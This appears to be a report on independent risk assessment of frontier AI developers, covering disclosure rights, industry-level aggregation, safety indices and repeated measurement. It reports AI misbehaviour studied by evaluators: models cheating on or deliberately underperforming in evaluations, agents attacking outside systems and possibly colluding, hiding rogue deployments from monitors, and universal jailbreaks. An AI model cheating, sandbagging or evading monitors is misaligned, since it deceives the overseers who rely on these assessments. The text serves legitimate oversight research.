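The case for a right to withdraw is that participation is voluntary and a company agreeing to its first assessment doesn't know what the assessor will find. GovAI suggests that this right could make developers more willing to take part, but offers no evidence of how many would refuse without it. An unpublished assessment still has some value because the company can use the findings to fix its safeguards.

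GovAI's version of the clause lets the developer block publication of the findings but still requires public disclosure of the engagement's purpose and dates. Readers would at least know that findings were withheld. They would probably assume the findings were bad, sometimes unfairly, since a company might withdraw because of a lawsuit or a merger. The company could give its reason publicly, and the assessor could say whether that reason fits what happened.

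The timing of the right to leave matters as much as the announcement. If companies can leave freely only until the assessor begins gathering evidence, none can leave because of what the assessor found. The assessor can then publish the list of participants, so that any later departure is visible. Some selection would remain, because a company that already knows its monitoring is poor may never join. The assessor can show which companies didn't join by also naming those it invited.

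A right to withdraw early gives a hesitant company much of the reassurance it might want, such as time for its lawyers to reconsider. A right to withdraw late and silently adds only the ability to hide a bad result. That may be acceptable in a private trial, but a report meant to describe the industry should not allow it.

### How US audit inspectors handle private criticism

US regulators of financial auditors face a similar conflict between candour and publicity. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the public part of an inspection report can describe deficiencies in individual audits. Criticisms of a firm's quality control system, the procedures it uses to make sure its audits are sound, stay private at first. The board can publish them only if the firm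 doesn't correct the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report.

The firm has to fix a problem to keep it private, whereas a company with a redaction right like Anthropic's can keep a problem private without fixing it. The PCAOB decides whether the fix is good enough, and a firm that disagrees can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, to review the decision. A firm can't escape a bad inspection by withdrawing unless it is willing to stop auditing listed companies.

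An assessor and an AI developer could write some disclosure rules into their contract. For example, the assessor might keep a weakness in monitoring out of the public report for 90 days, then publish it if the company had not fixed it. Twelve months would be far too long because agents' abilities and the systems that monitor them can change substantially from one quarter to the next.

Accounting and AI differ in what can safely be published when the deadline passes. A description of an accounting firm's weak quality control embarrasses the firm but rarely helps anyone commit a crime. Describing a gap in an AI developer's monitoring is most dangerous before the gap is fixed. At the deadline, the assessor should publish that the problem exists, how severe it is and that the company has not fixed it, but withhold the technical details until it is fixed.

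Under the PCAOB's system, someone choosing an auditor may have to wait a year to learn of a serious criticism, and will never see it if the firm corrects the problem in time. An assessor of AI developers could partly make up for this by publishing how many serious findings each company received and how many it has fixed, without describing them. Companies would have less to fear from those numbers than from the findings themselves, and readers could see whether a company that accepts private criticism also acts on it.

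## From company findings to an industry-level conclusion

Once an assessor knows what it may publish about each company, it has to combine the findings into a statement about the industry. It could describe the typical company or the worst one, estimate the chance that at least one company fails, or rank them all. These are answers to different questions, so the same evidence can look reassuring in one and alarming in another.

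### Four companies, several answers

Suppose an assessor estimates that one company has a 10% chance of a serious loss-of-control incident in the coming year and that three others each have a 1% chance (these figures are invented).

| Conclusion | Question it answers | All four companies | Riskiest left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | How risky is a company picked at random? | 3.25% | 1% |
| Median | How risky is a company in the middle of the group? | 1% | 1% |
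| Worst company | How risky is the most dangerous company? | 10% | 1% |
| At least one failure | How likely is an incident anywhere in the group? | 12.7% | 3.0% |
| Ranking | Which companies are safer than others? | Three tied, one last | Three tied |

No company in the example has a risk near the mean. The median would still be 1% even if the riskiest company were almost certain to fail. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors needs to know about the riskiest company. Members of the public have little reason to care which company causes an incident that harms them, so the chance of at least one failure usually matters most to them.

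To calculate that chance, the assessor multiplies the four probabilities of avoiding failure (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.873) and subtracts the result from 1. This assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one company doesn't change the probability of a failure at another. The assumption is doubtful for frontier developers, because they build similar models with similar methods, and a trick that defeats one company's monitors may defeat another's.

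In this example, assuming that failures are independent barely affects the answer. If the three safer companies failed only in years when the riskiest one did, the chance of at least one failure would be 10%. If no two companies ever failed in the same year, it would be 13%. But if all four companies had a 10% risk, the chance could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, and it would be 34% if failures were independent. When several companies are similarly risky, the assessor should therefore publish a range.

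Leaving out the riskiest company cuts the estimated chance of at least one failure from 12.7% to 3.0%, even though no company has become safer. A company could be left out because it withdrew, refused to join or was never invited.

The choice of rule also affects whether risk seems to be falling. Suppose that a year later the riskiest company has halved its risk to 5%, while the other three have each risen to 2.5%. The worst case is much better, the median is much worse, the mean has hardly moved and the ranking is the same. An assessor who chose the rule after seeing these results could truthfully report either progress or decline, so assessors should choose and announce the rule before the round begins.

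Most findings about companies are qualitative, but the same distinctions apply. METR concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. This is in effect a claim about the worst of the four companies, since one exception would make it false.

### Hiding one company among four

A company may agree to let the assessor publish a finding only if the report doesn't name the company. This gives little protection in a group of four, because each of the other three companies can rule itself out, and outsiders can often use public facts to rule out companies.

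An anonymous criticism in an industry report can harm a company it isn't about. For example, 80,000 Hours described a two-person rule for access to model weights as in place or planned at every company in the pilot except Meta. If an industry report included the finding that "one company" neither had nor planned such a rule, podcast listeners would conclude that it was Meta. They might be wrong, because the presenter had said only that he knew of no such rule there. Meta could then correct the mistake only by describing its security arrangements in public.

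An average can also reveal a single company's figure. If the assessor published the mean of 3.25% from the example above, and the three safer companies each announced that their own figure was 1%, anyone could work out that the fourth company's figure was 10%.

Vaguer wording conceals a company's identity only if it is also true of the other companies. Once readers have excluded three of four companies, "at least one company lacked the rule" identifies the fourth as clearly as "one company lacked the rule." Before publication, the assessor could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the confidential evidence to try to identify each unnamed company from the draft and public sources. If the colleague identifies a company, the assessor should treat the sentence about it as if it named the company, and let the company check it on that basis.

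### Nine companies graded on public evidence

An assessor that uses mainly public evidence has less reason to withhold company names. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered.

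Seven experts, most of them academics, then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best. They judged against absolute standards, so every company could in principle pass or fail. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas, using a scale on which A+ is worth 4.3, C 2.0 and F 0. It kept the individual experts' grades confidential.

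The table compares the results with those in the summer and winter 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
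| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Six of the seven companies graded in both summer editions improved, while xAI's score fell by almost half. The average for these seven rose from 1.40 to 1.47. But the institute had also added two companies with low scores, which brought the overall average down to 1.27, so a headline could have said either that the industry had improved or that it had declined.

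The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between winter and summer because its score dropped by 0.03, and the lower score is still listed as a C+ in one passage of the 2026 edition. Anthropic's overall score barely changed in a year, but its governance grade fell from A- to B while its safety frameworks grade rose from C to B-. That rise is odd, because one of the experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its earlier commitments had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

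The index itself also changed. OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B to C over the year, but the institute had also dropped two security tests from that area and added new indicators, including some on serious incidents and military use. Only four experts served on both summer panels. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in one edition and fell by more than half in the next, and readers can't tell how much of this came from the company and how much from the panel.

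The bigger limitation is the evidence behind the index. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safeguards from one that says little about them, and it leaves out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to what companies disclose, but a much weaker one to the risk inside them.

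The grades are still useful for judging an industry report that relies on confidential evidence. None of the three companies with failing grades (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took part in METR's pilot. If the grades bear any relation to risk, the pilot may have left out some of the riskiest developers, and its reassuring conclusions may not apply beyond the four participants.

### What twelve companies have promised

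Another way to describe an industry is to ask how good a company would be if it combined the best existing practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) did this for the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. A safety framework is a published policy on how a company will identify and manage catastrophic risks.

The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted subjects. A definite promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The researchers also published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute its result point by point.

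The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. To find out what was already achievable, the researchers took the highest score any company received on each criterion and combined these using the same weights. The result, which they call the "peer ceiling", was 54%.

| Subject | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
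| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The imaginary company with a score of 54% would have G42's annual external audits, a board risk committee like those at OpenAI and Naver, and Anthropic's system for anonymous complaints, among many other practices. Governance has the largest gap, probably because companies can copy such arrangements from banks and airlines but mostly haven't. The low ceiling for risk analysis suggests that there was little good practice to copy. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept.

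The 54% is evidence that other companies could promise more, but weaker evidence that they could do more. Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the criteria. Stelling and colleagues note that these companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this potential conflict of interest.

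All twelve companies scored 0% on promising to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Yet the four in METR's pilot did not require their approval for publication, so in this case their practice was better than their written commitments.

### The UK government's trend lines

A government evaluator can report on the industry without naming companies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, summarises two years of the institute's tests on more than 30 AI systems. The institute had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains that the findings also feed into the institute's daily work with developers. The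 institute thus informs companies privately and the public in general terms, much as METR did in the pilot, although it mostly tests models and does not assess whole companies.

Many of the charts show the best result any tested model had achieved by each date. In late 2023, for example, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. Tracking the most capable available system matters for risk because one sufficiently dangerous model is enough to cause harm. It also avoids ranking developers, and the AI Security Institute states that it did not intend to compare specific models or companies.

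By design, such a line can never fall, so it can't show that anything has become less dangerous. It would also be a poor way to measure safeguards, since an attacker can choose the system with the weakest defences. For safeguards, the institute instead reported that in every system it had tested, it had found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request.

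The institute also compared two leading systems released six months apart, identifying the later one only as "Model B". Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in Model B. The comparison shows that much stronger safeguards were possible, but the institute warned that progress can seem rapid or very limited depending on which systems it measures. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, so readers can't judge developers' safeguards by how capable their models are.

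Anonymity is more realistic with more than 30 systems than in a group of four. But if the systems are anonymous, customers can't avoid a poorly defended one, and the public can't press its developer to do better.

### Whether to name and rank companies

People who favour naming and ranking argue that companies improve when others can see how they compare. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company adopts a practice, its competitors can no longer easily claim that it is impossible. They cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But apart from one study of contraceptive use among Nigerian teenagers, presumably cited by mistake, this research is about corporations in general.

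The safety index offers more direct but mixed evidence. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. A year later, only Anthropic of the four had done so. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not answer the institute's survey in summer 2025 but did in 2026, by which time xAI had stopped answering it. Any of these changes may have had causes other than the index, such as new laws.

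Public comparison seems better at getting companies to publish documents and answer questions than at getting them to take on burdens that their competitors avoid. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic as the only company to run a trial with human participants to see whether its flagship model would help someone make a biological weapon. By summer 2026, none of the nine companies had run such a trial for the model under review. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

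If all the leading companies weakened their pledges equally, a ranking alone would not show the change, because their order would stay the same. This is a good reason to grade against an absolute standard, as the institute does, or to publish scores beside the ranks.

Opponents worry that ranking makes companies less candid. In a small example from the 2026 index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, and it admitted that external testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI evaluate such risks earlier. Companies that had disclosed nothing about this escaped that criticism, though their silence may have counted against them elsewhere. OpenAI still led in risk assessment, and the experts credited Alibaba Cloud with openness about its models' misaligned behaviour. Expert judges can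 reward candour, which a simple count of admitted problems can't, but a company's lawyers may not want to rely on judges doing so.

Companies can also rank well because of good paperwork. A company that writes an impressive policy and ignores it may outrank one with strong safeguards and a vague policy. Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores can't separate these cases. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Some indicators in the safety index are even further from safety practice. A company can gain credit for answering the institute's own survey. It can also gain credit for endorsing a statement that calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, although a company could oppose that prohibition and still run its systems carefully.

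Companies can also object to being rated on the same scale. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral responded to ranking last by saying the index doesn't suit its approach. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Its objection has some merit for indicators that assume the developer keeps control of its model. But Meta published a safety framework after years of releasing open models, so the objection doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published one.

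The rankings also disagree with one another. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the safety index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Each measures something different, since Stelling and colleagues counted only written commitments and the others also considered research and other conduct. But a company can advertise whichever ranking places it highest, and few readers will check what that ranking measured.

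The case for ranking companies is strongest when the evidence is public, because a company can't prevent anyone from grading its published documents. An assessor that works by invitation risks losing access if it ranks the companies that invite it, and that access provides the evidence that makes its judgement better than a reading of public documents. It can still name companies when it reports simple facts, such as who took part, what access each company gave and which questions each refused to answer. Publishing these facts puts some pressure on companies without requiring the assessor to reduce very different safeguards to a single score.

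## Repeating the assessment: timing and comparable measurements

An industry report covers one period, and developers keep changing their models, permissions and monitoring after it ends. To learn whether risk has since risen or fallen, an assessor has to repeat the assessment soon enough for the results to be useful and in a way that allows comparison with earlier results. These aims can conflict. An assessor who responds to events will examine something different each time, which makes the results hard to compare, but repeating the same tests on a fixed schedule may miss a new danger.

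### When to look again

An assessor can return on a schedule, after particular events or without warning, or can stay permanently. The table draws mainly on the comparison in GovAI's paper on embedded assessments.

| Timing | What it detects best | What it can miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic, such as every three or six months | Gradual change, and whether the company fixed earlier problems | Problems that come and go between visits, or that the company tidies up beforehand | Regular staff time on both sides, even if little has changed |
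| Event-triggered | The causes of an incident, or the effects of a new model or permission | Problems that nobody has noticed or reported | Work at short notice and hard to budget for |
| Unannounced | Differences between ordinary practice and practice prepared for visitors | Gradual change, unless visits are frequent | Vetting, equipment and supervision at short notice, and interrupted work |
| Continuous | Short-lived problems, and whether repairs keep working | Weaknesses that long-serving assessors have come to accept | Permanent staff, and a greater risk to independence |

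The main advantage of a schedule is that nobody has to decide whether another review is needed. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 had no schedule, and the follow-up was only tentative. If every review needs a new invitation, a company can invite the assessor when it expects a good result, and the published results will look better than the company's usual practice.

When events trigger reviews, assessors can use their limited staff where something has changed. GovAI's suggested triggers include a large gain in capability, wider access to tools, a change in monitoring or permissions, and a serious incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, investigators would check whether different copies of a model had colluded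 and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Assessors doing a scheduled review of a whole company would rarely have time for questions this specific.

But an event can trigger a review only if someone notices it. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's misuse classifiers would not have triggered one, because Anthropic did not know about it. An assessment every six months would have fallen within the gap at least once, although the assessor would still have had to test those classifiers to find it.

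Some triggers would also require reviews too often. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one internal model in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October. If each was more capable than the last, a rule requiring a review of every more capable internal model would have meant three reviews in about four months. With reviews that frequent, it might make as much sense to keep an assessor at the company continuously.

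Inspectors of food factories, drug manufacturers and nuclear materials already make unannounced visits. At an AI developer, GovAI warns, a surprise visit might force the company to pause or alter a large training run, and someone would still have to vet the visitors and prepare their equipment. A less disruptive option is to schedule the visit but choose the records at random, for example by asking on the day for all the alerts from a Tuesday seven weeks earlier. Staff can prepare for interviews, but they can't easily improve how they handled alerts seven weeks ago. This works only if the company has kept its logs, so the access agreement should set a minimum retention period.

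### What resident inspectors offer

US regulators keep inspectors permanently on site in several industries. According to GovAI, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, keeps a continuous presence at those with more than $500 billion in assets.

A resident inspector can see how a plant or bank works on an ordinary day and does not have to relearn its systems at every visit. At an AI developer, a resident assessor could also respond to an incident faster, because they would already have a laptop, permissions and some idea of whom to ask. GovAI therefore thinks continuous assessment is already warranted at frontier developers. Where it is not yet possible, GovAI suggests periodic reviews that last as long as the evidence requires, with extra reviews after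 important events.

The nearest equivalent so far is Anthropic's arrangement under which six METR employees have office space and broad access at the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

Six people may not be enough, even though a power plant has only two inspectors. A plant changes slowly, and its inspectors can compare what they see with detailed rules, whereas METR's staff have few agreed standards to apply and the systems they examine may change during the assessment. Jacob Krell of the security vendor Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with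 its documents. He contrasts them with the rotating teams of examiners at large banks. This is a vendor's opinion rather than a measurement, but METR and Redwood had a similar problem at OpenAI, where they had far more transcripts than they could read.

Residents may also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside. GovAI suggests having colleagues who are not embedded with the developer periodically review the findings. Rotating the residents would also help, but each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems, so some of the benefit of continuous access would be lost.

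Assessors could be rationed using a threshold like the one for banks. They could stay permanently at the few companies with the most capable internal models and visit the others periodically. A company could move from periodic visits to permanent assessors as its models improved, much as a growing bank crosses the $500 billion threshold.

Continuous access alone does not make results comparable. Assessors learn where to look, so they may find more weaknesses in their second quarter than in their first even if the company has become safer. They can correct for this by repeating a fixed set of tests every quarter, over the same number of working days, and reporting those results separately from their other findings. Reviews with no set end date are also hard to compare, since a team that searches for six weeks will usually find more than one that searches for three.

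### How much can change between rounds

If an ability doubles at a steady rate, it grows between two rounds by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the interval divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 6/4, or about 2.8, over six months.

| Time between rounds | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
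| Three months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Six months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Twelve months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |

METR's original research on time horizons found a doubling time of about seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) wrongly attributes a four-month doubling time to the original chart, though that figure is close to more recent estimates. The difference matters most when assessments are far apart. Over a year, time horizons would grow eightfold at the four-month rate, but only about threefold at the seven-month rate.

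The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, began as an annual publication in January 2025. That October, its leaders published an interim update because they thought a single annual report could not keep up with AI progress. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) reports that the longest tasks the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. That tripling in seven months implies a doubling time of about four and a half months.

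The delay between gathering evidence and publishing it also matters. METR published the pilot's industry report seven weeks after it stopped gathering evidence. At the four-month doubling rate, time horizons would have grown about 1.3-fold in those seven weeks, and 1.8-fold between the beginning of February, when some of the evidence dates from, and publication.

Readers also have to rely on each report until the next one appears. With six months between rounds and seven weeks to publication, the evidence is more than seven and a half months old just before its replacement comes out, enough time for 3.7-fold growth. If the assessor and the companies cut the delay to one week, that growth falls to 2.9-fold without additional rounds. Time spent negotiating redactions therefore leaves the public with older evidence, even when nothing important ends up redacted.

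An assessor can also set the interval based on how much growth in time horizons it will tolerate. If time horizons should at most double before new findings replace the old ones, the interval and the delay together can't exceed four months. With a seven-week delay, the interval can be at most about ten weeks.

These calculations track time horizon, which measures one kind of ability rather than risk, so an eightfold increase does not make a company eight times as dangerous. Agents with the same time horizon are less dangerous if the company restricts their permissions and someone reads the monitoring alerts. In the pilot, METR's reassuring conclusion rested largely on agents' weakness at stealth and strategy, which time horizons do not measure directly. Risk could therefore stay low through several doublings and then rise quickly if agents became good at hiding their actions.

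Even as a measure of ability at work, time horizon may overstate how fast models are improving. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models do much worse on real research tasks than on benchmarks. Naam reports that the length of internal tasks OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. This is a good reason to ask every company for the same kind of data, but a weaker reason to wait longer between rounds, since a company can change its monitoring or its agents' permissions in an afternoon.

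### What to keep and what to change

The pilot's three core questions can stay the same even if every test changes, and the definitions should stay fixed too, even when they are inconvenient. METR's definition of a rogue deployment, for example, leaves out the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A second round should cover attacks like theirs, but it would be better to add a new threat description, such as "authorised agents that attack outside systems", and report it beside the old one than to widen the old definition. Widening it could raise the number of rogue deployments simply because the term covered more. Assessors will have to add threat descriptions in this way because they can't foresee every way in which agents will cause trouble.

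Each round also needs a cutoff date for new evidence. For example, the assessor might examine the most capable model each company was using internally on 31 March. Without this rule, a company that started using a powerful model in the first week of April could look safer than a competitor that did so in the last week of March. Companies should know the date in advance only if the assessor can also see what they were about to introduce. Otherwise, some might delay a model by a few days.

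A fixed rating scale can be hard to apply because a rating may change when a company learns more about a risk, even if the risk has not grown. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report retroactively worsened the rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons because the company had found a gap in its classifiers. The danger had already been greater than the earlier rating indicated.

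An assessor who changes a rating should therefore explain whether the company changed, the evidence improved or the assessor corrected a mistake. If the earlier rating was wrong, the assessor should publish a correction to it, as companies do when they restate old accounts. Otherwise, anyone who plots the ratings will see a sudden deterioration that never happened.

Assessments need harder tasks as models improve. Only five of the 228 tasks METR used to measure time horizons in spring 2026 would take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements in this range were too unstable for precise comparisons.

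*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that interval spans about 15 months of growth. An assessor who returned after six months could easily fail to detect the 2.8-fold improvement expected in that time. The comparison may be somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest if both models attempt the same tasks, since an unusually easy task would raise both scores. But this helps little if both models pass nearly everything.

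METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that in one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Performance on tasks that a computer can check continued to improve exponentially.

An assessor should report results for these two kinds of task separately. If METR averaged them, progress could appear to slow in the month it added tasks that require judgement. Separate results would also show whether the weakness at judgement, which made the pilot's conclusion less worrying, is disappearing.

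### Linking an old measure to a new one

When an assessor replaces a test, the cleanest way to keep results comparable with earlier assessments is to run both the old and new versions on the same models. Economists do something similar when they change the goods in a price index.

Suppose a developer's best model in spring has a time horizon of 6 hours on the old tasks. By autumn the assessor has harder tasks, and the best new model scores 12 hours on those. It looks as if the time horizon has doubled. But the assessor also runs the spring model on the new tasks, where it scores only 4 hours. On the same tasks, then, the improvement is from 4 hours to 12, which is threefold. (These numbers are invented.)

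One overlapping model is enough for this calculation, but several are needed to convert a whole series. If the new tasks give about two-thirds of the old figure for every model, the assessor can rescale the old results. If the ratio varies from model to model, the two sets of tasks measure somewhat different abilities, and no single factor will convert one into the other. The assessor should then publish two lines that overlap for a few models. The overlapping models must also be ones that both tests can measure, which excludes any model that passes every old task, because its result shows only that the old test has reached its limit.

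METR has kept part of this record. It puts results from versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time-horizon measure on the same web page, according to its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026. It has also studied how results change with the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. An assessor that changes the scaffold and the tasks together cannot tell which change altered the score, so it should change them one at a time on at least some models.

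Side-by-side testing requires access to the old model. Developers retire models, and an assessor may have had access to an unreleased one for only a few weeks. Each access agreement should therefore let the assessor run the previous round's model again, on the developer's computers if necessary. This would be a small burden compared with the other access an assessor needs, but the company has to agree to it before the old model is gone.

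Monitoring results are harder to compare across assessments because the company learns from the last test. If an assessor repeats the attacks from its previous report, the monitors should catch nearly all of them, since the company has had months to block those methods. This shows that the company made the repairs, but not that its monitors would catch a different attack. The assessor also needs attacks that the company has never seen. Ideally, it would run these against both the current monitors and an archived copy of the old ones. If the new attacks succeed 60% of the time against the old monitors and 20% against the current ones, the monitors have improved at catching more than the attacks in the previous report.

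Linking can't fix a measure that was misleading from the start. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its time-horizon results on unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of people. Most of the original tasks could be scored automatically, involved no other agents and carried little penalty for mistakes. If the people METR timed were all 30% too slow, the error would largely cancel out in a comparison of two models. The objection about realism is more serious for repeated measurements, because developers can improve models fastest on tasks that a computer can score. The measured time horizon could then keep rising even if performance on messy work, where mistakes have consequences, improved much less.

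### When the measure itself breaks

#### A correction and a scoring rule

METR corrected a modelling error in its time-horizon estimates in March 2026, while it was gathering evidence for the pilot. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, that is less than six weeks of growth, so it did not overturn the trend. But comparing corrected figures with uncorrected ones could still distort the growth measured between two rounds. If the true growth was 2.8-fold, but the assessor compared a corrected new figure with an uncorrected earlier one that should have been 20% lower, the growth would appear to be only about 2.3-fold.

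The assessor can fix this by recalculating every earlier result with the new method, but only if they have kept the outcome of each run as well as the final estimates.

Differences in how evaluators score cheating can cause a much larger problem. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than 24 times the lowest, which equals more than 18 months of apparent progress if time horizons double every four months.

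None of the obvious rules for scoring a run in which the model cheated is quite right. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task without cheating, when it may just have found an easier way. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving it out tends to remove the tasks that would show what the model can't do, because models cheat most on hard tasks.

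The assessor should choose one rule for how cheating affects the main figure before seeing the results, keep it in later rounds, and publish the figures under alternative rules beside it. If the rule changed between rounds, an assessor could report very rapid growth or a sharp decline for the same two models. Closing the loophole and running the task again would give the best evidence of what the model can do without cheating. The assessor should also report how often the model cheats as a separate result, because the pilot used such behaviour as evidence of what agents might attempt.

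Cheating can distort a model's score, and METR notes that capable models may also deliberately do worse on evaluations. It says it has improved the automated monitors that look for both. If the monitors improve between rounds, the assessor will find more cheating even if the models cheat at the same rate, so the assessor should also run the new monitors on the old transcripts.

#### A trial that changed because people did

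METR's randomised trials with software developers show that results may not stay comparable even when the procedure is unchanged. METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task and compared how long the work took. Models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. In a follow-up, newer models appeared to speed developers up, but METR concluded in February 2026 that the method had become unreliable.

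Some developers declined to join the trial, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to make that work much faster and did not want to do it without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the trial measured. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once. If three agents work on three tasks during the same hour, it is unclear how much of the hour to count toward each task.

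Randomisation could not solve this, because it applied only to the tasks that developers were willing to submit. METR decided to change the study and explore alternatives, such as using AI to analyse transcripts of coding agents.

An assessor of AI developers could face the same kind of selection. Companies may withhold their most sensitive models, and teams that depend heavily on AI may be least willing to stop using it for a controlled test. By recording what people declined to submit and why, the assessor could at least see whether the selection was getting worse. If 5% of teams refused in one round and 40% in the next, the assessor could learn very little from a change in the average.

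#### What people say about their own productivity

A survey doesn't require taking AI away from anyone. In 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and expected the effect to grow. METR gave reasons to be sceptical of the size of these figures.

Self-reports at Anthropic were much higher. Employees estimated a 12-fold productivity gain in autumn 2026, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The 12-fold figure isn't directly comparable with the survey's, because being more productive is different from doing more valuable work. For example, AI might let someone run ten times as many experiments, most of which were not worth running before.

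People also have to imagine how long their work would take without AI, which probably gets harder as they use it more. When METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey in May, it cited its earlier research showing that people often give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Repeating the survey with the same wording would not remove this bias, which may also change between surveys.

An assessor can still make surveys more useful by asking the same people each time and tying some questions to specific work. "How long did your last three experiments take, from idea to result?" is easier to check against records than "How much more productive are you?" If answers to the general question change, the assessor should investigate, but give little weight to the exact productivity multiple people report.

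### What METR repeated in autumn 2026

As of 20 November 2026, METR listed two risk assessment exercises, one from February to March and the other from August to October. The second exercise's dates match those of METR's investigation of research acceleration at Anthropic, which differed from the pilot in most respects.

| | February to March | August to October |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic |
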